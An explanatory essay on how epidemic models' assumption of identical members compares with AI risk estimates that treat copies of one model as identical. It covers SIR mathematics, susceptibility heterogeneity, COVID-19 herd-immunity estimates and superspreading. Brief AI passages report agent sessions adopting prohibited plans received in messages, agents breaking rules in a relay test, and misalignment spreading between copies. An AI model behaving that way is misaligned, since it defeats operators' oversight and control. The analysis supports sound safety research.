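# Treating AI copies as identical: what epidemic models do and do not teach AI risk models

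## Two kinds of model that treat their members as identical

Epidemiologists forecast outbreaks with compartmental models, which sort a population into a few states, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and treat everyone in the same state alike. Many people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe make a similar-looking simplification. A company deploys one trained model as thousands or millions of copies, and the estimate treats those copies as one agent repeated many times. *Coloured Epidemic Models* (2026), a mathematical paper on outbreaks in varied populations, points out that ignoring differences between people can bias estimates of how readily a disease spreads and of how much immunity is needed to stop it. It is harder to tell whether treating AI copies as identical biases risk estimates in a similar way, partly because "identical" covers several different assumptions.

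### The epidemic model

The standard compartmental model goes back to Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927). They wanted to know why epidemics end, and showed that one can die out while many people are still susceptible and the germ is as strong as ever. At the time, people usually explained the end of an epidemic by saying that everyone who could catch the disease had caught it, or that the germ had weakened.

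In the modern notation of Siegenfeld, Kollepara and Bar-Yam (2021), in *Modeling complex systems*, the letters s, i and r stand for the fractions of the population that are susceptible, infectious and recovered (or dead). Three equations describe how the fractions change over time:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

Here β is the rate at which one infectious person would pass on the disease if everybody else were susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. The product si comes from assuming that every pair of people is equally likely to meet, which epidemiologists call homogeneous mixing. A fraction s of an infectious person's contacts are then with susceptible people, so new infections occur in proportion to si.

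The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the transmission rate multiplied by the average length of an infection. It is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. The second equation then becomes di/dt = γ(R0·s − 1)i, so infections grow while s is above 1/R0 and decline once it falls below. The herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, is the share of the population that must be immune or already infected before infections decline. If R0 is 2.5, s must fall to 0.4, so the threshold is 60%.

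The epidemic doesn't stop there. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time altogether and leaves ds/dr = −R0·s, which integrates to s = exp(−R0·r) for an outbreak that starts from a handful of cases. At the end nobody is infectious, so r equals 1 − s, and the fraction s that escapes has to satisfy

s = exp(−R0(1 − s)).

Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, read this as a consistency condition in which the share of people who escape (the left side) must equal the probability that any one susceptible person escapes, given all the infection that the others produce (the right side). With R0 = 2.5 the solution is s ≈ 0.107, so about 89% of the population catches the disease, which is the epidemic's final size. The final size exceeds the 60% threshold because, by the same equations, about 23% of the population is infectious when the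 threshold is crossed. Those people go on infecting others, though on average fewer than one each.

These three equations are only a special case in the 1927 paper. Diekmann and his co-authors complain that people often misquote it as the source of the susceptible-infected-recovered model "and nothing more". In the general version, infectiousness and the chance of recovery or death can vary in any pattern over the course of an illness. R0 is then a person's total infectiousness over the whole illness, and the final-size equation stays the same, so assuming constant rates is harmless for this purpose even though it is false for real diseases. Siegenfeld and colleagues make the same point about the extra disease stages that modellers often add for realism, which change the timing of the curve but not its final size.

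Kermack and McKendrick restricted even the general version of their model to the case where "all members of the community are initially equally susceptible to the disease". They fitted their constant-rate curve to plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906, treating human plague as a reflection of plague in rats. They listed the assumptions this required, including uniformly susceptible rats, an equal chance of infection for every susceptible rat, and constant rates of infectivity, recovery and death. "None of these assumptions are strictly fulfilled", they wrote, and they told readers not to deduce the values of the constants from the curve.

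A false simplifying assumption matters only if it changes the estimate. The assumptions of constant recovery rates and equal susceptibility are both false, but only equal susceptibility makes the estimate of an epidemic's final size wrong. Likewise, it is easy to show that AI copies differ, but the differences matter only if they change the quantity being estimated.

### One trained model, many copies

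Training a large language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts and acts well. The resulting weights define the model. To use it, an operator loads them onto chips and supplies some text, and the computer repeatedly calculates what should come next and adds it to the text. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. Another data centre can load the same weights, so running a second copy takes hardware and electricity but no further training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, contrasts this with educating another human expert.

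In the sense that matters for risk, a copy (often called an "instance") is one running session of the model with its own context. Several copies can share a machine, since the same loaded weights can serve many sessions at once. A copy's context consists of its instructions, its task, any stored memory, the results of the tools it has used and the messages it has received. One copy may be repairing a bank's payment software while another summarises a patient's notes, and although both have the same weights, their contexts may have almost no text in common. An agent that works for hours also keeps adding to its own context, so it changes over the course of the job.

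That difference can directly affect safety. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions of the same model that are in different behavioural states at the same time, although their weights are identical. One session has a clean context and does its job, while another has adopted a prohibited plan that it received in a message.

How many copies there are depends on what one counts. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI had the computing power to run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI noted that an older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers for the same company, some 500 times fewer. These figures date from October 2025,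 and capacity has grown a good deal since. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that capacity for running agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. None of these estimates counts actual sessions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do, since useful work also needs local information, tools and permissions.

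There is also some dispute about whether the session is the right unit to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether the law should count one agent or seventeen. It proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which could group sessions together or split them. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) contrasts treating each conversation as an individual with treating the whole model, across all its conversations, as one. The session is more useful for forecasting, because contexts differ between sessions and a failure has to begin in a particular one. "The same model" also needs a definition. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes models that come from the same original training run from models whose weights match exactly.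 Here, only an exact match counts as the same weights, so a version that a company has trained further for a special purpose is a different but closely related model.

### Sameness, mixing and independence

Calling the members of a population identical can mean that they have the same properties, or that each member is equally likely to meet any other. Siegenfeld and colleagues list the two separately among the assumptions of the basic epidemic model. Equal infectiousness and equal susceptibility describe individuals, and equal connectivity describes the network between them.

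A population can have identical members without mixing at random, or mix at random without having identical members. Suppose two villages of the same size have no contact with each other, their inhabitants are physically identical, and a disease with an R0 of 2.5 reaches one of them. About 89% of that village falls ill and nobody in the other does, so the total is roughly 45% of the combined population. A model that mixed the two villages at random would predict 89% of everybody, and the error would have nothing to do with differences between people. Conversely, the passengers on a crowded ship may mix almost at random even though half of them are vaccinated. The distinction also matters for policy, because a model with random mixing cannot represent a travel restriction.

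Copies of an AI model can break either assumption. Two copies of a coding agent that work for rival firms may never communicate, while ten copies on one project read each other's files all day. All twelve have the same weights. A forecaster could correctly assume that they have the same tendencies but still badly misjudge how far a bad idea would spread among them.

Variables can be identically distributed without being independent, which is why statisticians name both properties in the phrase "independent and identically distributed". Two outcomes are independent when knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose each of a thousand copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail on a typical day, and a day without any failures occurs roughly once in 23,000 days. If instead all the copies share one hidden flaw and a single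 event triggers it everywhere, all thousand fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other 99. Each copy has the same 1% risk in both cases, and the average is ten failures a day. The phrase "one agent repeated many times" fits either case.

Assuming that AI agents fail independently can understate or overstate risk, depending on the question. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, reports a test in which two agents worked in relay with shared state. One broke the rules in 16.9% of 1,600 runs and the other in 11.5%. If their failures had been independent, both would have broken the rules in about 2% of runs, and at least one in about 26%. The actual figures were 8.5% and about 20%, because the failures tended to occur in the same runs. Assuming independence would therefore have understated the chance of a double failure by a factor of more than four and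 overstated the chance of at least one failure.

Failures can cluster for at least two reasons. Agents built on the same model share its flaws, and agents that interact can also pass problems to one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists, distinguishes these two causes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the concern about shared flaws for AI agents generally, since a small number of similar models may come to power many of them.

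The basic epidemic model links its members only through transmission. It assumes that they are identical and mix at random, but not that they are independent, since each person's risk rises with the number of others who are infectious. A risk estimate for AI copies can instead treat them as identical and independent, with no contact between them, or as a single decision-maker whose copies all act together. Knowing that both fields "assume homogeneity" therefore tells us little about how their models link one member's behavior to another's.

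### The question, and who has asked it

Ignoring the differences between AI copies may not bias risk estimates in the way that ignoring the differences between people biases epidemic forecasts. For the two biases to match, copies with the same weights would have to differ in something that affects the outcome, and leaving out that variation would have to push the estimate in the same direction as it does for a disease. In the simplest epidemic case, a model that assumes everyone is equally susceptible overstates the final size of the epidemic. The relay test suggests that for AI copies, even the direction of the bias is an open question.

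The answer would affect how companies and regulators test models. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that developers' risk reports should cover bad behaviour that spreads between copies after release. Researchers at City St George's in London reported in August 2026 that a model can pass its tests when run alone and still produce outcomes nobody chose when run alongside copies of itself.

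Nobody appears to have published this exact comparison as of December 2026. Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab come nearest. They apply an epidemic model to agent sessions, let different model families spread bad behaviour at different rates, and note that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. They do not estimate the forecast error from treating all copies of one model as identical. Nagaraj and Lee have a theory of shared exposure and contagion, with parameters they call illustrative, but they draw it from financial risk research and do not compare it with the epidemiology of varied populations. The comparison has to draw on two literatures, one on how variation changes epidemics and the other on how copies of AI models behave and fail.

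## How differences in susceptibility shrink an epidemic

When people differ in how easily they catch a disease, those who catch it most easily tend to catch it first. Once they have recovered with immunity or died, the people still at risk are harder to infect, on average, than the population was at the start. This process, called selective depletion, makes an epidemic stop growing sooner and end smaller than the basic model predicts, even if average susceptibility at the start matches the model's assumption.

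### A population of two types

Suppose a disease has an R0 of 2.5, as in the earlier example, and half of the population has a susceptibility of 1.8 while the other half has 0.2, for an average of 1. People mix at random, and all who catch the disease are equally infectious. At first, about 90% of new cases occur in the more susceptible half. By the time 65% of that half and 11% of the other half have caught the disease, 38% of the population has had it. The remaining 62% have an average susceptibility of only 0.65. Each case therefore infects about 2.5 × 0.62 × 0.65 ≈ 1 other person, and new infections stop increasing. In a uniform population, they would have kept increasing until 60% had caught the disease.

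The basic model has only one brake, the falling number of susceptible people. Here their average susceptibility falls too, and the two reductions multiply.

Vaccinating people at random doesn't have this second effect. It protects the vulnerable and the resistant in equal proportion, so the average susceptibility of the unvaccinated stays at 1 and the threshold stays at 60%, however much people vary. The same population therefore has a higher threshold for random vaccination than for infection. In *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks*, Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that the herd immunity threshold is not even well defined when people differ, because it can also depend on how the outbreak began.

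### The gamma formulas

Real populations have a range of susceptibilities. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, give each person a fixed susceptibility x, with an average of 1 across the population. They measure how much susceptibility varies with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean.

At any moment, a person of average susceptibility faces some rate of infection, which depends on how many people are infectious. Adding up that rate over time gives the cumulative exposure, Λ. Someone with susceptibility x has escaped infection so far with probability exp(−xΛ), and the share of the population still susceptible is the average of that probability over everyone. If x follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family of skewed distributions over positive numbers), the average has a simple form:

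s = (1 + CV²Λ)^(−1/CV²)

As CV shrinks to zero, this becomes exp(−Λ), the result for a uniform population. The average susceptibility of the people who remain is 1/(1 + CV²Λ), which equals s^(CV²). Multiplying R0 by the share still susceptible and by their average susceptibility gives the number of people each case now infects, R0·s^(1+CV²). Infections stop growing when that number reaches 1, so

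threshold = 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1+CV²)).

For the final size, the total exposure over the whole epidemic is R0 times the share of people who caught the disease, as in the basic model. Substituting Λ = R0(1 − s) into the first formula gives

s = (1 + CV²R0(1 − s))^(−1/CV²).

With a CV of 1, about 63% of people are less susceptible than average, and 5% are more than three times the average. If R0 is 2.5, the threshold falls from 60% to 1 − 1/√2.5, or about 37%. The final-size equation becomes s = 1/(1 + 2.5(1 − s)). Its solutions are s = 1, which means no epidemic, and s = 0.4, which means 60% of the population catches the disease, compared with 89% in the uniform case.

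The direction of this effect doesn't depend on the gamma distribution, but the exact numbers do. Because exp(−xΛ) is convex in x, a varied population always has more people escaping infection at a given exposure than a uniform one with the same average susceptibility. The gamma distribution is convenient because it keeps its shape as the epidemic removes people, with the same CV and a falling mean. Neipel, Bauermann and colleagues (2020), in *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves*, give some further justification for using it by showing that a broad class of other distributions converges to it during an epidemic. But when Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, used a lognormal distribution of susceptibility, the threshold fell less steeply as the CV rose.

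### Variation in exposure

People also differ in how many others they meet. Someone with twice as many contacts is twice as likely to catch the disease, and also infects twice as many people after catching it. For gamma-distributed contacts, Montalbán and colleagues find that each case infects R0·s^(1+2CV²) others, so

threshold = 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1+2CV²)).

With an R0 of 2.5 and a CV of 1, this gives about 26%, and the same model gives a final size of about 48%. The effect is larger because early infections remove the people most likely both to catch the disease and to spread it. Later cases occur among people with fewer contacts, who have fewer chances to pass it on.

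The following table shows how the results change with the CV when R0 is 2.5.

| CV | Threshold, susceptibility varies | Final size, susceptibility varies | Threshold, exposure varies | Final size, exposure varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 89% | 60% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 80% | 46% | 75% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% | 26% | 48% |
| 2 | 17% | 29% | 10% | 19% |

These comparisons hold R0 fixed, which is the right choice for a forecaster who has estimated R0 from the early growth of an outbreak. But variation in contacts itself raises R0, by a factor of 1 + CV² over a uniform population with the same average number of contacts. Suppose a uniform population has an R0 of 1.25, so that about 37% of it would catch the disease. At the same average contact rate, a CV of 1 raises R0 to 2.5 and the final size to 48%. Whether a uniform model overstates or understates the outcome can therefore depend on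 whether the modeller measured R0 or the average contact rate.

Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) prove in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling* that variation in infectiousness does not change the course of a large outbreak if it is unrelated to susceptibility, although it does affect whether an outbreak takes off.

### Estimates for COVID-19

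The mathematics predates COVID-19, but the pandemic made the size of the effect matter in practice. In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) modelled a population with six age groups and three levels of social activity. They took the age groups' contact rates from a survey. Half of each age group had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts and a quarter had twice as many. They simulated a first epidemic under restrictions, lifted the restrictions, and looked for the case in which the first epidemic had left just enough immunity to prevent a second.

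In a model by Britton and colleagues with an R0 of 2.5, differences in age and activity lowered the herd immunity threshold from 60% to 43%. Activity had the larger effect, lowering the threshold to 46% on its own, while age structure alone lowered it to 56%. At the 43% threshold, 78% of the most active teenagers had caught the disease, but only 15% of the least active people over 60 had. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and presented the 43% as an illustration, not a best estimate.

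Neipel and colleagues considered much greater variation. With a CV of about 3.2, their model has a threshold of 8% and a final size of 14% for the same R0. They fitted it to reported cases and deaths in Germany in the first half of 2020, and found that the curve could be reproduced well either by strong variation or by a uniform population whose contacts had fallen sharply. One well-fitting version with strong variation implied that only 0.13% of infections were fatal. At 0.9%, the rate that Gomes and colleagues assumed for Britain, the same number of deaths would mean about a seventh as many infections, or little more than 1% of Germans. Variation would have had to be extremely large to stop the epidemic at that point on its own.

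Gomes and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure the variation. They fitted three models to daily COVID-19 deaths in England and Scotland from March 2020 to February 2021. Susceptibility varied in one model, exposure in another, and the third was uniform. A single adjustable curve represented everything else that changed transmission, including lockdowns, voluntary caution, the seasons and the evolution of the virus. The two models with variation gave thresholds of 25–27% for England and 26–29% for Scotland, compared with about 63% and 66% in the uniform model.

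The models with variation also fitted the deaths much better. Their estimated CV for exposure, 1.12, is close to what surveys of social contacts have found (0.7 to 1.5, with a mean of 0.9). Their estimated CV for susceptibility was about 1.5, but there were no comparable data to check it against. With no precautions, England would have had about 460,000 deaths according to the uniform model and about 225,000 according to the model with variation. Gomes and colleagues conclude that uniform models exaggerate both the size of epidemics and the benefit of interventions, because they attribute to lockdowns declines that selective depletion partly caused.

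### Low thresholds and later waves

Even lower estimates circulated during 2020. An opinion article on lockdown policy, *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, cited the 43% figure alongside estimates of 10–25% and 10–20%. If the lowest had been right, several badly hit cities would have been close to herd immunity after one wave.

Stockholm is a useful test because Sweden kept schools open and imposed fairly light restrictions. Carlsson and colleagues report that antibody data suggest roughly 11% of people in the region had been infected by the end of the first wave, and about 22% by February 2021, after the second. The first wave ended far below the 60% that the basic formula gives for an R0 of 2.5, which they take as a sign that uniform models overestimate spread. But the number of people who had been infected then doubled, so the first wave did not end because the region had reached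 lasting herd immunity at 11%. England also had a large second wave, with daily deaths peaking at over 1,200 in January 2021.

In a well-known failed forecast, Sweden's health authority predicted at the end of April 2020 that the country would approach herd immunity in May. According to *An Ultrametric Random Walk Model for Disease Spread*, the models behind that prediction treated the Swedish population as homogeneous. The failure therefore doesn't count against the theory that differences in susceptibility shrink an epidemic.

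Defenders of low thresholds reply that a threshold depends on the virus and the conditions. Winter raises transmission, and the alpha variant behind England's January peak was about 30% more transmissible than the original virus. Gomes and colleagues put the English threshold at 30–33% for alpha and 36–40% for the later delta variant. I think this reply is theoretically correct, but it makes the threshold much less useful for deciding when to lift restrictions. By November 2021, almost 70% of England's population was fully vaccinated and, by Gomes and colleagues' estimate, about 25% had been infected. They thought it might have been reasonable at that point to expect herd immunity soon, but the omicron variant then spread rapidly in December.

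### Reading variation from an epidemic curve

An epidemic curve can turn down because the most susceptible people have already been infected or because people are staying at home. Daily death counts look much the same either way, which is why the German data fit both explanations.

The British estimates have the same weakness. When Gomes and colleagues used only the first wave, up to July 2020, their estimate of the threshold depended on what they assumed about behaviour after the first lockdown. It was about 34% (range 25–57%) if transmission stayed at its lockdown level until July, and about 15% if transmission began a steady 120-day return to normal. The estimate narrowed to 25–29% only when they used a longer data series that included a second wave.

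How a model represents behaviour also affects how strongly the data favour variation. In another test, Gomes and colleagues tied transmission to an index of how strict government rules were. The models with variation still fitted better than the uniform one, but their advantage on a standard measure of fit shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size, and the thresholds rose to 27–36%. A uniform model with a more flexible account of behaviour might close more of the gap. Gomes and colleagues also warn that their narrow error ranges may suggest too much confidence, since they fixed several uncertain quantities in advance, including the fatality rate.

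Carlsson and colleagues show why the shape of an epidemic curve reveals so little about how susceptibility varies. They simulated a population with three relative levels of susceptibility (1, 0.1 and 0.02) and an R0 of 1.66. About 68% of people escaped infection, twice as many as in the uniform model. They then simulated an otherwise uniform population in which 57% of people were completely immune from the start, and the two epidemics were almost indistinguishable. This helps forecasting, because a modeller can replace the unknown distribution with a single number, the share of people who seem to be immune. But the modeller still has to estimate that number from an outbreak, and changes in behaviour distort the estimate.

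### Differences that fade

The formulas assume that each person's susceptibility or exposure never changes. Some differences last for years, such as those between a nurse and a person who works alone at home, but others last a week. A person who goes to three parties in early March is at high risk then but may be at low risk by May.

Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, modelled epidemics with both kinds of difference. They write the number of people each case infects as R0·s^λ and call the exponent λ the immunity factor. It is 1 in a uniform population. In the gamma model it is 1 + CV² when susceptibility varies and 1 + 2CV² when exposure does. During a fast first wave, short-lived differences also raise λ, because the people who are socially active that month catch the disease and are no longer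 susceptible. Later, other people become active, and that part of the protection disappears.

Tkachenko and colleagues estimated a λ of between 4 and 5 for the first wave, using hospital and death data for New York City and Chicago. They estimated a long-run value of only about 2 from studies of face-to-face contact. They also estimated that 30% of people in New York had been infected by June 2020. If R0 is 2.5 and λ is 4, each case then infects 2.5 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.6 others, and the epidemic shrinks. If λ is 2, each case infects about 1.2 others, and the epidemic can grow again. They concluded that New York had reached a temporary collective immunity and could still have later waves.

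They also simulated the extreme case, in which people differ greatly at any moment but everyone has the same average activity in the long run. R0 was 2.5, restrictions cut transmission by 30% for the first 100 days, and people's activity levels reshuffled over about 150 days. The first wave ended early, but second and third waves followed, and total infections eventually came close to 60%, the threshold for a uniform population. Short-lived differences did not lower the threshold in the long run, but they broke the epidemic into waves, which prevented most of the overshoot to 89%.

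Gomes and colleagues dispute how much this matters for Britain, arguing that their estimates were similar whether they used one wave or two. This reply is weak because their first-wave estimates ranged from 15% to 34% depending on the assumption about behaviour. Their results for Britain correspond to a λ of about 3.2 to 3.5, between the short-run and long-run American values. For England's estimated R0 of about 2.7, a λ of 2 would put the threshold near 39%, compared with their estimate of 25–27%. Both are well below the uniform model's 63%, so the two groups agree that lasting variation lowers the threshold but disagree about how much of the variation lasts.

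There is little direct evidence on how much of the variation in people's contacts persists over time, because most contact surveys record a single day. A Belgian survey that Gomes and colleagues reanalysed covered two days for each person. The CV was 1.4 on one day and 1.6 on the other, but only 1.1 for people's two-day averages. Two days of data are too few to show how much variation would remain over a year. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* explains that lockdowns complicate the matter further, because they changed who met whom and therefore who acquired immunity.

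### Immunity that fades

Selective depletion also requires infected people to stay out of the susceptible group. In the journal version of their paper, Montalbán and colleagues (2022) let recovered people keep a fraction σ of their original susceptibility. In the worked example, with an R0 of 2.5 and a CV of 1, a σ of 0.2 raises the threshold from 37% to 50%. If σ exceeds 1/R0 (0.4 here), there is no threshold. The disease then circulates permanently and everyone eventually catches it, however much susceptibility varies.

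Immunity that wears off has a similar effect. The people who lose immunity first are often those who caught the disease first, and they tended to be the most susceptible, so their return to the susceptible group undoes the selection that slowed the epidemic. New variants that evade immunity also return people to this group, and births add people who have never had the disease.

### What the effect requires

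Differences between individuals shrink an epidemic only if they last at least as long as the forecast period. If they reshuffle faster than the disease spreads, and a person's current risk of catching it doesn't predict their later risk or infectiousness, the population behaves as if everyone were average.

Selection also matters only when exposure continues after the most susceptible people have been infected. If everyone meets a hazard once, briefly, with an average infection risk of 1%, about 1% of people catch the disease, whether they all have the same risk or a few have nearly all of it. In the worked example, the uniform epidemic exposes an average person to a total Λ of about 2.2, and 89% catch the disease. The same total exposure from an outside source would infect only 69% of a population with a CV of 1. When the disease spreads from person to person, the share falls further, to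 60%, because fewer cases produce less exposure for everyone else.

Finally, infection has to remove people from the group at risk, at least for a while. Someone who can catch the disease again the next day, as easily as before, can keep spreading it. Whether AI copies meet these conditions depends on how they influence one another, and especially on whether a copy that has taken up a bad behaviour can do so again after an operator resets it.

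Even when all of these conditions hold, the way people mix can work against the effect. When people mix at random, the loss of the most susceptible people protects everyone else equally. This isn't true when people live in households, and Bootsma and colleagues point to a model in which household structure raises the threshold instead of lowering it.

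## How uneven spreading changes whether an outbreak takes off

The formulas for an epidemic's final size assume that the epidemic has already started. Whether it starts is partly luck, since the first infected person may recover without infecting anyone. The basic model leaves out this luck because its equations track fractions of a very large population, where even the smallest number of cases grows into an epidemic whenever R0 is above 1. Carlsson and colleagues proved that differences in infectiousness do not change the size of a large epidemic. These differences can, however, greatly reduce the chance that one occurs.

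### The first few cases

Epidemiologists study the start of an outbreak with a branching process, in which each case infects a random number of people, each of those people infects a random number of others, and so on. The model can ignore the shrinking number of susceptible people because few people have caught the disease at this stage.

*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) describes a version of the model that many later studies use. Each person has an individual reproductive number, which is the number of people they would infect on average. These numbers follow a gamma distribution with a mean of R0, and the number of people each case infects varies by chance around that person's average. The number of infections per case therefore follows a negative binomial distribution with a mean of R0 and a variance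 of R0(1 + R0/k). The dispersion parameter k measures how evenly people spread the disease. The coefficient of variation (CV) of the individual reproductive numbers is 1/√k, so a very large k means that everyone is nearly equally infectious. A k of 0.1 gives a CV of about 3.2, and a few people then cause most infections.

Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out by itself. If the first case infects n people, the outbreak dies out only if all n of their chains do, which has probability q^n. Averaging q^n over the negative binomial distribution gives

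q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. If R0 is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the actual probability. The table shows the results for an R0 of 1.5.

| Spreading | Cases that infect nobody | Outbreaks that die out | Average number the first case infects, if the outbreak survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (k very large) | 22% | 42% | 2.1 |
| k = 1 | 40% | 67% | 3.2 |
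| k = 0.1 | 76% | 93% | 12.6 |

The last column shows that outbreaks which survive uneven spreading grow faster at first. If outbreaks that have died out count as zero, the average number of cases in each generation is the same for every k (1.5, then 2.25, and so on). At a k of 0.1, only 7% of outbreaks survive, so those 7% must eventually contain nearly all the cases. Each surviving outbreak becomes about 15 times as large as the overall average, compared with 1.7 times when everyone is equally infectious, which puts it about five generations ahead. Afterwards both kinds of outbreak grow at the same rate, because differences in infectiousness average out once there are many cases. Estimates of R0 based on the first weeks of outbreaks that grew large enough to notice therefore tend to be too high.

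These probabilities are for a single introduction. Ten separate introductions at a k of 0.1 have about an even chance of starting an epidemic, and a hundred are almost certain to start one.

The basic model's constant recovery rate also makes some illnesses much longer than others, so people differ in how many others they infect even if they are identical in every other way. In a branching process this gives exactly k = 1. The assumption was harmless for the final size, but it raises the probability that an outbreak dies out from 42% to 67%. Miller (2007), in *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population*, showed that modellers had been wrong to treat varying recovery times as equivalent to a fixed one.

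### Who infects and who catches

If everyone is equally easy to infect, differences in infectiousness don't change the final size of an outbreak. The people who have caught the disease so far are a random sample, so they are as infectious on average as the people who haven't. The final-size equation of Bootsma and colleagues therefore includes only average infectiousness.

Miller's analysis shows that reversing the direction of every transmission swaps the chance of an epidemic with its size, the fraction of people it infects. Transmission can be drawn as arrows from each person to everyone they would infect if they caught the disease. A first case starts an epidemic if a path of arrows leads from that person to a large part of the population, and a person catches the disease in an epidemic if a path leads to them from that large part. Differences in infectiousness change how many arrows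 leave each person, so they affect the chance of an epidemic, while differences in susceptibility change how many arrive, so they affect its size. When people don't differ in either, the chance and the size are equal. With an R0 of 1.5, for example, both are 58%.

Miller checked this in a simulated network of 100,000 people with an average of four contacts each. He kept the average chance of transmission fixed and varied how long people stayed infectious. Epidemics were most likely when every infection lasted exactly five time steps. They were least likely when some people stayed infectious indefinitely and infected all their contacts, while the rest recovered before infecting anyone. When an epidemic did occur, it infected the same share of the population in every version.

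This has a practical use. Suppose R0 is 3 and a health service can halve transmission in one of three ways.

| Measure | Chance that one case starts an epidemic | Final size if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every case's infectiousness | 58% | 58% |
| Isolate half of all cases completely | 29% | 58% |
| Make half of all people immune | 58% | 29% |

All three measures reduce the reproduction number to 1.5. Isolating some cases completely works best while the outbreak might still die out, and making some people immune works best once the outbreak can't be stopped.

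In *The role of super-spreaders in modeling of SARS-CoV-2*, Rousse, Carlsson and colleagues (2022) tested whether these results hold in a city of realistic size. They wanted to know whether superspreading could explain why antibody surveys after the first wave found that under 20% of people in most European countries had been infected, when standard models predicted at least 60%. They simulated a city of one million people with 100 initial infections and an R0 of 1.3, and ran each version 1,000 times. With a k of 0.11 or more, nearly every outbreak took off and ended close to the size the standard model predicts. With a k of 0.05, about 17% of outbreaks died out, but the rest still ended near the standard prediction. In the most extreme distribution, in which a few people could infect more than 1,000 others, about 90% of outbreaks died out.

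Superspreading alone therefore can't explain a first wave that infects many people and then stops early. For a k of 0.05, the simple extinction formula predicts that 9% of outbreaks starting from 100 cases will die out. Rousse and colleagues observed about twice that share in their simulations and couldn't explain the difference.

### When superspreaders infect superspreaders

Differences in infectiousness average out only if each new case's infectiousness is unrelated to that of the person who infected them. It may not be, because people in crowded housing or busy workplaces often infect others in the same conditions. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel, 2025) adds a parameter δ for this similarity. If the person who infected you would infect ten more people than average, you would be expected to infect 10δ more than average.

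Even a small δ can matter, because most cases catch the disease from a superspreader. If they inherit a little of that person's infectiousness, the typical case is more infectious than the typical member of the population. Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel show that an epidemic can then take off even if the population average, m, is below 1, provided that δ exceeds

(1 − m)/(1 − m + 1/k).

When m is 0.9, the critical value of δ is about 0.09 if k is 1 and about 0.01 if k is 0.1. In their simulations with the same m and a k of 1, a δ of 0.08 increased the size of a 1-in-100 outbreak from about 100 cases to about 1,000.

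They then estimated δ from 47 reconstructed outbreaks of 13 diseases. In more than two thirds of these, their average estimate of δ was above 0.1. The outbreaks are not a representative sample, and half of them had 32 cases or fewer, so the individual estimates are rough. Even so, they show that assuming independence by default is risky. A modeler who uses the population's average infectiousness could conclude that an outbreak is impossible when it isn't.

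### Variation in contacts

Variation in contacts raises R0 by a factor of 1 + CV² because of who catches the disease first. If people mix at random, someone with x times the average number of contacts is x times as likely to be among the early cases and, once infected, infects x times as many people. The average early case therefore infects E[x²]/E[x] times as many people as the average person would. This ratio equals 1 + CV² because x averages 1. Bootsma and colleagues describe this as a well-known result that matters most for sexually transmitted diseases.

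Suppose the average person would infect 0.8 others. A model in which everyone has the same number of contacts predicts that no epidemic can occur. But if contacts instead follow a gamma distribution with a coefficient of variation of 1, R0 is 1.6 and an epidemic is possible. One randomly chosen case has about a 28% chance of starting an epidemic, which would infect about 28% of the population.

The same selection explains why your friends tend to have more friends than you do. Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking dynamics of superspreading through contacts, exposures, and transmissions*, compared three networks in which people had an average of five contacts. A randomly chosen contact had an average of six contacts in the most even network and 16 in the most uneven one. At the same chance of transmission per contact, R0 would be three times as high in the uneven network.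 (The increase is slightly different from 1 + CV² because people in a fixed network can't reinfect whoever infected them.)

Freedman and colleagues also tracked how this advantage fades. The average number of contacts among infected people rises at first, as the disease reaches the best-connected people, and then falls as they recover. They proved that this average peaks in less than half the time the number of infected people takes to peak. Measures that target highly connected people therefore work best early, often before an outbreak looks serious.

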